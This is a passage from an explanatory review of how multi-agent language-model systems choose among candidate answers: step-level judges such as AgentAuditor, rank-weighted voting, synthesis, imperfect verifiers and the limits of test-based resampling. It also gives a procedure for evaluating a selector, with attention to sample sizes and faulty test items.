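| 6 | | The result lies between 3 and 6 hours, as it should for a combination of the two pumps. |

A judge that evaluates whole texts reads all ten entries. Solution B is longer, its arithmetic is correct, and it appears to include two checks. But the check in step 5 succeeds only because it uses the wrong rate from step 3, and the remark in step 6 is false, since two pumps must be faster than either alone.

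A step-level judge that sees one step from each branch reads the two shared steps and the two versions of step 3, but not the extra material in solution B. It only has to decide whether two pumps together deliver 300 or 150 litres an hour. The first pump delivers 200 by itself, so 150 can't be right.

The published example is similar. Six friends each eat 6 slices of cheese pizza and 4 of pepperoni, and the two kinds of pizza are cut into different numbers of slices. One agent added the slices together before converting them to whole pizzas, and another counted the host as a seventh eater. AgentAuditor rejected each branch at the step with the mistake and returned the correct total of 6 pizzas.

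### How often AgentAuditor recovers a correct answer

Yang and colleagues tested the system on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). They separated questions the majority got right from those where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was correct. The "solver" is a model that works out the problem afresh instead of choosing one of the candidate answers.

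| Percentage correct | Majority vote | Ordinary judge | Solver | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answer outnumbered | 0.00 | 6.70 | 34.65 | 65.35 |
| GSM8K, majority right | 100.00 | 89.60 | 76.87 | 97.28 |
| AMC, correct answer outnumbered | 0.00 | 72.73 | 3.64 | 81.82 |
| AMC, majority right | 100.00 | 83.33 | 75.00 | 91.67 |

The ordinary judge's score of 6.70% is probably a misprint. AgentAuditor leads the judge by roughly 9 points on both tests in the paper's text, but by 59 points on GSM8K in the table. A score of 56.70% would match the text. It would also fit the paper's overall results, in which the ordinary judge beat the vote on GSM8K in all five agent systems tested, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. A judge that overturned a tenth of the correct majorities and recovered only 6.70% of the outnumbered correct answers would normally do worse than a vote.

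The paper does not state how many questions these percentages are based on. On GSM8K, the smallest sample that gives both 65.35% and 34.65% is 101, with 66 and 35 correct answers, but no whole number out of 101 gives 6.70%. A sample of 127 would give 65.35%, 34.65% and, if the judge had 72 correct answers, 56.69%. On AMC, the smallest sample that fits all three methods is 55, with 45 correct answers for AgentAuditor, 40 for the judge and 2 for the solver. AgentAuditor would then lead the judge by five questions, too few to be convincing.

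The solver's 3.64% shows that solving afresh can fail badly. The models in these experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a single agent with a plain prompt solved only 8% of the AMC problems. A model that can't produce a solution may still recognise the better of two steps.

Larger tests with three agents give clearer results. They used MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, and TriviaQA, which contains general knowledge questions. On each set, the vote was wrong on about 287 questions that an agent had answered correctly. The table shows how many of these each method recovered and how many correct votes it overturned. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

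| Method | MuSiQue: recovered | MuSiQue: overturned | TriviaQA: recovered | TriviaQA: overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 147 | 131 | 152 | 192 |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 124 | 63 | 105 | 73 |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 186 | 80 | 137 | 32 |

The ordinary judge recovered about half of the lost answers on both MuSiQue and TriviaQA, and on TriviaQA it recovered more than AgentAuditor did. But it also overturned correct results, nearly as many as it recovered on MuSiQue and more than it recovered on TriviaQA. AgentAuditor's main advantage was that it overturned fewer correct results.

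Training improved AgentAuditor's results considerably. Yang and colleagues took questions where agents had disagreed, found the point where a correct branch split from a wrong one, and trained the judge to prefer the correct branch. In the mathematics experiments, they concentrated on cases where the majority had been wrong. AgentAuditor beat the vote by 2.5 points on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA without training, and by 4.4 and 3.5 points with it. The ordinary judge had no such training, so comparing it with the trained version overstates what the tree alone achieves.

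### Where the step-level comparison breaks down

Comparing single steps works only if the program finds the step where the solutions diverge. If one agent writes that the pumps deliver 300 litres an hour and another writes 150 in otherwise identical words, the program may treat the two steps as the same and merge them. The judge would then never see where the disagreement began. If the agents use different methods from the start, their solutions share no steps, and the judge has to compare two approaches from the first line.

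The comparison also misses errors in the steps both agents share. If both had miscalculated the first pump's rate, the judge would receive that rate as settled background. The judge may also see more than the disputed step, since it receives the next few steps of each branch. A longer extract would again include solution B's misleading check.

The judge's instructions still give some weight to presentation. They ask for concise, evidence-dense reasoning as well as correct arithmetic and sound logic, so a well-written wrong step could have an advantage. Reordering the branches changed 11.9% of the trained judge's decisions on MuSiQue and 6.1% on TriviaQA, although overall accuracy barely moved.

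The gain over voting was also smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.4 to 0.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already answered more than 92% of the questions correctly. The experiments didn't include any of the leading models of 2026, whose remaining mistakes may be harder to trace to one obvious step.

AgentAuditor also gives its judge the number of agents on each branch and describes it as a hint. The judge's instructions are to decide by the quality of the reasoning, not by popularity, but it may still use the count. This could partly explain why the judge tends not to overturn correct majorities.

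## Combining votes, rankings and outside checks, and testing the result

AgentAuditor lets its judge decide how much the number of supporters should count. A fixed formula can instead combine that number with the judge's ranking. A popular mistake can then lose to better-ranked answers, and an answer with one persuasive justification can lose to an answer that several agents agree on.

### A vote weighted by rank

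Ji and colleagues tested such a formula. A judge ranks *k* candidates from best to worst, and a program numbers their positions from 0. The candidate at position *i* receives a vote worth

*w* = (*k* − *i*)ᵗ

The program adds up the votes for each answer and reports the answer with the highest total. The exponent *t* sets the judge's influence. When *t* is 0, every vote is worth 1 and the rule is an ordinary majority vote. As *t* rises, the top positions count for more.

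Suppose eight agents answer the potato puzzle. Three answer 50 kg, which is correct, and five answer 99 kg. The judge ranks an answer with a detailed but wrong justification first and the three correct answers next.

| Position *i* | Answer | Weight when *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 kg | 64 |
| 1 | 50 kg | 49 |
| 2 | 50 kg | 36 |
| 3 | 50 kg | 25 |
| 4 | 99 kg | 16 |
| 5 | 99 kg | 9 |
| 6 | 99 kg | 4 |
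| 7 | 99 kg | 1 |

The combined rule correctly picks 50 kg, by 110 to 94, because three agents agree on that answer and the judge ranks all three fairly high. A majority vote would pick 99 kg by five to three, and taking the judge's favourite would also give 99 kg.

The result depends on the exponent:

| *t* | Total for 50 kg | Total for 99 kg | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 99 kg |
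| 1 | 18 | 18 | Tie |
| 2 | 110 | 94 | 50 kg |
| 3 | 684 | 612 | 50 kg |
| 4 | 4,322 | 4,450 | 99 kg |
| 5 | 27,708 | 34,068 | 99 kg |

With eight candidates and *t* = 5, the top vote is worth 32,768 and the other seven add up to 29,008, so the judge's favourite always wins. With nine candidates, this is no longer guaranteed, because the top vote is worth 59,049 and the other eight add up to 61,776. A developer who changes the number of agents therefore has to choose the exponent *t* again.

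The rule can also reject a correct answer that the judge ranked first. When *t* is 2, wrong candidates ranked second and third together outweigh it by 85 to 64 if they give the same answer.

### What the combined rule gained

Ji and colleagues applied these rules to 81,390 stored sets of eight candidates, drawn from 16,278 multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written and ranked the candidates. Every rule used the same text and rankings, so only the final choice differed.

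| Rule | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53 |
| Majority vote | 63.82 |
| Top-ranked candidate | 69.04 |
| Combined rule, *t* from 2 to 4 | 70.82–70.95 |

Choosing the judge's top-ranked answer instead of the most common one gained 5.22 percentage points, and combining the ranking with the vote added at most another 1.91. Ji and colleagues compared the exponents on the same questions they used to report the results, which usually overstates how well the best one performs. This matters little here because exponents from 2 to 4 gave almost identical results.

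Gains this large may not carry over to other systems. In this test, voting raised accuracy by 21 points over a single candidate, but in the same paper's medical experiment a vote of five agents gained only 1.2 points. The prompts that steered each attempt towards a different option probably explain much of the difference, because they spread the candidates across the options and a vote can cancel out that spread.

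Judging helped most when between an eighth and five eighths of the model's answers to a question were correct. In that range, the top-ranked candidate beat the vote by 7.87 points. Below an eighth, the advantage was 6.02 points. Above five eighths, the judge lowered accuracy by 3.22 points, because the vote was already reliable and the judge sometimes overruled it. About 3,240 questions, or one in five, fell into this last group.

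The 3.22-point loss applies to the top-ranked candidate. The combined rule should lose less on such questions because it still gives weight to the number of votes for each answer. A developer can't switch the judge off for just these questions, because nobody can identify them without an answer key. Agreement among the candidates is at best a rough guide to which questions they are, since agents can also agree when they share a mistake.

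### More candidates and the cost of judging

The judge's advantage over voting shrank as the number of candidates grew. With two candidates, the judge's top-ranked answer was right 13.52 points more often than the vote. When two answers differ, a vote can only pick at random, so any useful judgment improves on it. The advantage was still clear at 12 candidates, but the differences at 14 (0.75 points) and 16 (−0.34 points) could be due to chance. This comparison did not include the combined rule, which might keep an advantage with more candidates.

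When exactly one of six candidates was correct, the judge's top-ranked candidate beat the vote by 40.1 points. The judge must have ranked the correct candidate first at least 40% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. When a quarter or more of the candidates were correct, the vote beat the judge by 4.0 points with six candidates and 8.2 points with 16.

Even with 16 candidates, the benefit depended on which agents wrote them. When Mimo v2.5 wrote the candidates without internal reasoning, the vote was right 20.28% of the time and DeepSeek's top choice 57.73%. With Mimo's reasoning switched on, the vote was right 61.83% of the time and DeepSeek's top choice 64.79%. DeepSeek could reason before ranking in both cases, so much of the larger gain may come from its ability to solve questions the agents could not.

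Ji and colleagues estimate that, with up to six candidates, the ranking step cost between US$0.10 and US$0.39 for every 1,000 correct answers gained over the vote. With 14 candidates, the estimate was US$6.28, because the gain was so small that a system would have to judge about 133,000 questions to get 1,000 more right, compared with about 7,400 with two candidates. With 16 candidates, ranking produced no gain over the vote.

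The real cost was probably higher, because the researchers estimated the number of tokens from the length of the stored text. That text leaves out the judge's internal reasoning, which providers usually charge for.

### Picking an answer or writing a new one

A system can also have a model write a new answer from all the candidates. Maryanskyy and colleagues compared this with picking one candidate. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed 42 tasks, six from each of seven categories that included coding, fiction, ethics and mathematics. Judges compared each method's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the method did as well as the single Claude Opus answer.

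| How the system produced its answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of judges picked one candidate | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The agents voted for one candidate | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet wrote a synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges had picked the winning candidates, so they were partly grading their own choices. With independent judges, the difference between picking and synthesis fell by about half, from 0.631 to 0.299. But the independent panel was weak. One of its three judges called a tie in 99.6% of comparisons, so the researchers excluded that judge, and the other two called ties in 76.7% and 50.3%.

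The order of the three methods stayed the same, but the experiment doesn't show that picking returns more correct answers. The judges stated their preferences without an answer key, so a detailed wrong answer could have won. The synthesis may also have been at a disadvantage, because Claude Sonnet wrote it and had to beat an answer from Claude Opus, which is from a more capable tier. A stronger writer or several rounds of revision might have produced a better synthesis.

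*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) provides evidence from questions with known answers. Its system runs one model as four agents. One revises its answer in response to a critic, another plans before it solves, a third writes eight answers and has a judge pick one, and the last reasons step by step. A "synthesis agent" then produces the final answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, this agent only picks one of the four candidates after reading their justifications, so those results reflect how it chooses between existing answers.

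The paper reports how often the system recovered an outnumbered correct answer:

| Model | Outnumbered correct answers | Recovered | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 140 | 58 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 170 | 56 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 206 | 61 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 46 | 22.0 |

These samples are large enough to show that the judge recovers a substantial minority of such answers. The 95% confidence intervals are about 34% to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% to 28% for DeepSeek.

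The paper also lists a "net accuracy gain" of 2.1% to 2.4%, but this is the number of recovered answers divided by the number of questions, without subtracting the correct majorities that the system overturned. For Gemini 3 Flash, the published totals show that the system also missed about 90 correct answers that were not outnumbered. In about 31 of these cases, all four agents disagreed. The other 59 or so must include ties and cases where the correct answer had the most support. A vote would have kept the correct answers with the most support, so the true gain over voting could be much smaller than the 56 recovered answers suggest.

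The judge seems to have needed some agreement among the agents. When all four answers from Gemini 3 Flash differed and one was correct, the system picked the correct one about 28% of the time, hardly better than the 25% expected from a random pick.

Kankariya and Arık's own test of the prompts doesn't support their claim that part of the system's success comes from telling the judge to choose without further deliberation. On the 170 outnumbered answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the judge recovered 49 when told to trust its instinct and 57 when told to reason step by step.

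The system did merge candidates on 300 difficult finance questions, where a model graded the answers against experts' checklists. The merged answer scored 0.393 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.344 for the best single agent. Merging also beat the best single agent with the other two Gemini models. It suits this kind of grading because the merged answer can include correct points from several candidates. It doesn't help when a question has only one correct value, such as the weight of some potatoes, because blending answers of 50 kg and 99 kg produces nothing useful.

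Running the system with web search on 2,158 exam questions using Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $5,616, or about $2.60 per question. Internal reasoning made up 96% of the output tokens, so a cost estimate based only on the visible text could be far too low.

### Checks that ignore the wording

The methods so far depend on a model's opinion of the justifications, while an outside check tests the answer itself. For the potato puzzle, a program can calculate the percentage of water in each proposed weight. The potatoes contain 1 kg of solids, so 50 kg of potatoes would be 49/50, or 98%, water, as the question requires. A weight of 99 kg would be 98/99, or about 99%, water, so the check rejects it however well an agent argues for it.

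The program has to start from the facts in the question. If it starts from the agent's claim that the potatoes lost 1 kg of water, it will calculate 100 − 1 and confirm the wrong answer.

Different tasks allow different checks:

| Check | What it can establish | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Running code against tests | The program gives the expected output for those inputs | It fails on an input that no test covers |
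| Recomputing a quantity | The number follows from the formula and the inputs | The formula or an input is wrong |
| Looking up a source | A document supports the claim | The document is wrong, out of date or about something else |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The formal statement differs from the question |

A check can also reject correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that programs that mark mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers. A program written to accept "50 kg" might reject "half the original weight".

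*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes sound, general checks as rare. Even where one exists, it may settle only part of the question. In the spectrograph case, recalculating the brightness of the stars and looking up the detector's limit would settle most of the disagreement, but neither would show whether a one-hour exposure means an hour with the shutter open or an hour of observing time.

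### The ceiling on an imperfect check

If a check sometimes passes wrong answers, generating more candidates helps only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's answers to a question are correct. The check passes a share *τ* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, so it passes

*q* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

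of all answers. If the system generates *N* candidates independently and reports a random one of those that pass, the probability that it reports a correct answer is

P(correct) = (*τp*/*q*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction *τp*/*q* is the share of passing candidates that are correct, and adding candidates cannot raise the result above it.

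The table shows an example in which 20% of answers are correct and the check passes all of them.

| Candidates | At least one correct | Reported correctly, check passes 10% of wrong answers | Reported correctly, check passes 1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% | 58% |
| 16 | 97% | 71% | 94% |
| 64 | 100% | 71% | 96% |

A better check helps far more here than extra candidates. On a harder question, where only 5% of answers are correct, the check that passes 10% of wrong answers limits accuracy to at most 34%.

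The same formula applies to a judge that accepts or rejects answers. With plain explanations, the average judge in the JUPE experiment accepted about 87% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If 20% of the answers were correct, the ceiling with such a judge would be 24%, compared with 20% for picking at random. A system can do better by voting among the candidates that pass, provided the correct ones agree more often than the wrong ones.

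Adding more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge with a majority vote makes an accepted answer less likely to be correct if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. For example, if acceptance rises from 80% to 90% for correct answers (an increase of an eighth) and from 40% to 50% for wrong ones (an increase of a quarter), a smaller share of accepted answers is correct. In Iyengar's data, majority voting had this effect on MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA.

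### Tests that miss a wrong program

Researchers have studied imperfect checks most closely in programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. When they ran the passing programs against a much larger set of tests, those from weaker models failed more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

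The paper, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, also assigned a penalty to reporting a wrong program. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing program is more likely to be wrong on a hard task.

Iyengar later measured a different rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. This rate was higher for stronger models on three sets of programming tasks. The two findings are compatible because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. For checks that give a score instead of a pass or fail, the increase came from where the developer set the passing mark.

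Better tests can catch some of the errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses a model to search for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. In one example, a newly generated input showed that a program for a contest problem was wrong, although it had passed every test in the benchmark. Benchmarks with incomplete tests count some wrong programs as correct, so they also overstate oracle accuracy.

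Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by a model. In *Verification Trap* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues studied a case in which the tests can contain the same mistake as the program. They added a misleading sentence to programming tasks, such as one implying that lists would arrive sorted, but left the hidden tests that decided correctness unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task and a set of tests to choose among them.

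The misleading sentence lowered the accuracy of the chosen program by 4 to 14 percentage points in all 11 combinations of model and test set. It also raised the share of tasks on which a correct program existed but the system chose a wrong one, by 0.4 to 8.4 points. The models had written fewer tests with inputs that contradicted the false sentence. For Qwen-32B, the share of these tests fell by 18.9 points. In one task, the chosen program worked only when the numbers came in a certain order, and all the model's tests used that order.

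He and colleagues then tried several remedies with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Writing more tests of the same kind raised accuracy by 0.97 percentage points, and generating more programs lowered it slightly. Methods that relied less on those tests, including a separate review of each program's robustness, raised it by 4.05 to 5.40 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 148 tasks, so these gains would amount to six to eight tasks. It makes sense that these methods helped, but the sample is too small to measure the benefit reliably.

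A selector that writes its own checks should base them on the original question, not on a candidate answer's justification. The checks can still be wrong if the question itself contains a false statement.

### Sources and formal proofs

A source helps a selector choose only if the selector uses it to compare the candidates. Kankariya and Arık gave Google Search to their four agents but not to the selector. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, oracle accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 56.0% to 64.6%, and final accuracy rose from 49.9% to 58.4%. The agents found more correct answers, but the selection gap stayed at about six points.

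Search results can also mislead the judge. It still has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and a detailed but irrelevant passage might persuade it. The check is strongest when the claim is narrow enough to compare directly with the source, such as a date or a number in an instrument's manual.

Machine-checked proof is the strictest of these methods. An agent writes its argument in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how fluent the agent's explanation is. For this reason, Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false passes.

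The weak point is translating the question from ordinary language into a formal statement. An agent could formalise the potato puzzle as "if 100 kg of potatoes lose 1 kg of water, 99 kg remain" and prove it without error. The theorem is true but doesn't answer the question. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original, which is much quicker than checking the whole argument. Agents can also work from one formal statement that a person has already approved, so only their proofs differ.

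### How to test a selector

None of these rules is best everywhere, so a developer has to measure how they perform on the system's own questions. Ji and colleagues recommend checking first whether the agents produce correct answers at all, then how well the judge recognises them, and only then which rule to use. Together with the experiments on justifications, this suggests the following test:

1. **Store the candidates.** Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face. Save each agent's answer and justification before any discussion, so that every rule can work on the same material.
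2. **Measure oracle accuracy.** If the agents rarely produce a correct answer, a better selector can't help much. If oracle accuracy is well above the system's accuracy, look at the lost answers.
3. **Separate the questions by support.** Put outnumbered correct answers, ties and correct majorities in different groups. Report how many outnumbered answers each rule recovers and how many correct majorities it overturns.
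4. **Vary the detail.** Rewrite the justifications at different levels of detail, keep the answers and the number of supporters fixed, and run the selector again.
5. **Report both kinds of error.** If the judge accepts or rejects answers, give its rejection rates for correct and wrong answers separately.
6. **Compare the rules on new questions.** Choose the judge, the prompt and the exponent *t* on one set of questions and report the results on another.

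The fourth step is the one that can show whether detailed wrong reasoning is the cause. It needs four versions of each question:

| Version | Correct candidate's justification | Wrong candidate's justification |
|---|---|---|
| A | One line | One line |
| B | One line | Full |
| C | Full | One line |
| D | Full | Full |

If the selector picks the wrong answer more often in version B than in version A, the more detailed wrong justification is influencing its choice. Version C shows whether detail helps a correct answer as much. Version D shows what happens when every agent writes at length, as most do by default. A shortened wrong justification has to keep the mistake, or the selector will have less evidence against the answer as well as less detail. Each version should appear several times with the candidates in different orders.

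The developer can use the results to decide what to change. If only version B causes problems, asking every agent for the same kind of justification may be enough. If version D is also worse than version A, the detail itself favours wrong answers, and hiding the justifications may work better.

Iyengar's results support using a small labelled sample to choose a rule. His method, SPLIT, uses such a sample to set how many candidates to generate, which models to use and how much checking to do. On new tasks, it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

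### How many questions are enough

The number of correct answers a system loses is often much smaller than the number of questions in the test. Tian and colleagues used 198 science questions, but the system lost only 16 correct answers. In five of those cases (31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 59%), at least two agents had been right. Sixteen cases are too few to tell whether such losses are rare or make up most of the lost answers.

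The researchers would need about 330 lost answers to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. At the rate they observed, collecting that many would take roughly 4,000 questions.

Comparisons between two rules have the same difficulty, because only the questions on which the rules give different results can show which is better. Suppose a new rule corrects 12 answers and spoils 5. Two equally good rules would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the new rule is better. This is true whether the test has 200 questions or 2,000.

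Errors in the answer key are also concentrated among lost answers, because a system that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. The spectrograph question may be an example. A developer should check the key for every lost answer before concluding that the selector chose wrongly.

### Faulty test items

A large sample does not help if the test items are broken. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how broken items produced a convincing false result. The study tested how well judges tell correct answers from wrong ones in Turkish and English, and a model wrote the wrong Turkish answers. One judge, GLM-5.2, scored 64% in Turkish and 96% in English.

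The 32-point difference seemed solid because it had appeared with 50 items and remained with 500. In a controlled test, GLM scored 61% when DeepSeek had written the wrong answers and 100% when Gemini had, which seemed to show an interaction between the writer and the judge. Ballı also found a plausible explanation in the languages GLM had been trained on.

He then read the DeepSeek items. A setting meant for the judges' one-letter replies had also limited DeepSeek's answers to five tokens. Of these answers, 81% were the start of a phrase such as "Of course", 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were fragments. None was usable as a wrong answer. After he corrected the setting, GLM scored 100% on the Turkish items too.

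The same fault distorted a real preference. When DeepSeek judged answers in Turkish, it chose the version with a bullet point 43% of the time if the answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time if they were 16 words or longer. A test on short items alone would have got the direction of the preference wrong.

A developer who has a model rewrite justifications runs the same risk. The model might correct the mistake while shortening the text, change the answer or stop halfway, and the developer could wrongly attribute the effect of any of these to the level of detail.

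Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every version before calculating any results, and reporting their lengths. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item. The same chance requires 44 items if 10% are faulty and about 460 if 1% are, so reading only a few items can easily miss rarer faults.

Programs can catch some of the rarer ones if the researcher alters the text by a fixed rule. In a set of 50 sentences that were each meant to have a number changed, Ballı deliberately left 20 unaltered, and a simple comparison of the old and new text found all 20. In a test of detail, a program could cut each justification to chosen sentences and confirm that the final answer and the sentence with the mistake are still there. It can't check whether the shortened argument still makes sense, so a person has to read some of the results.
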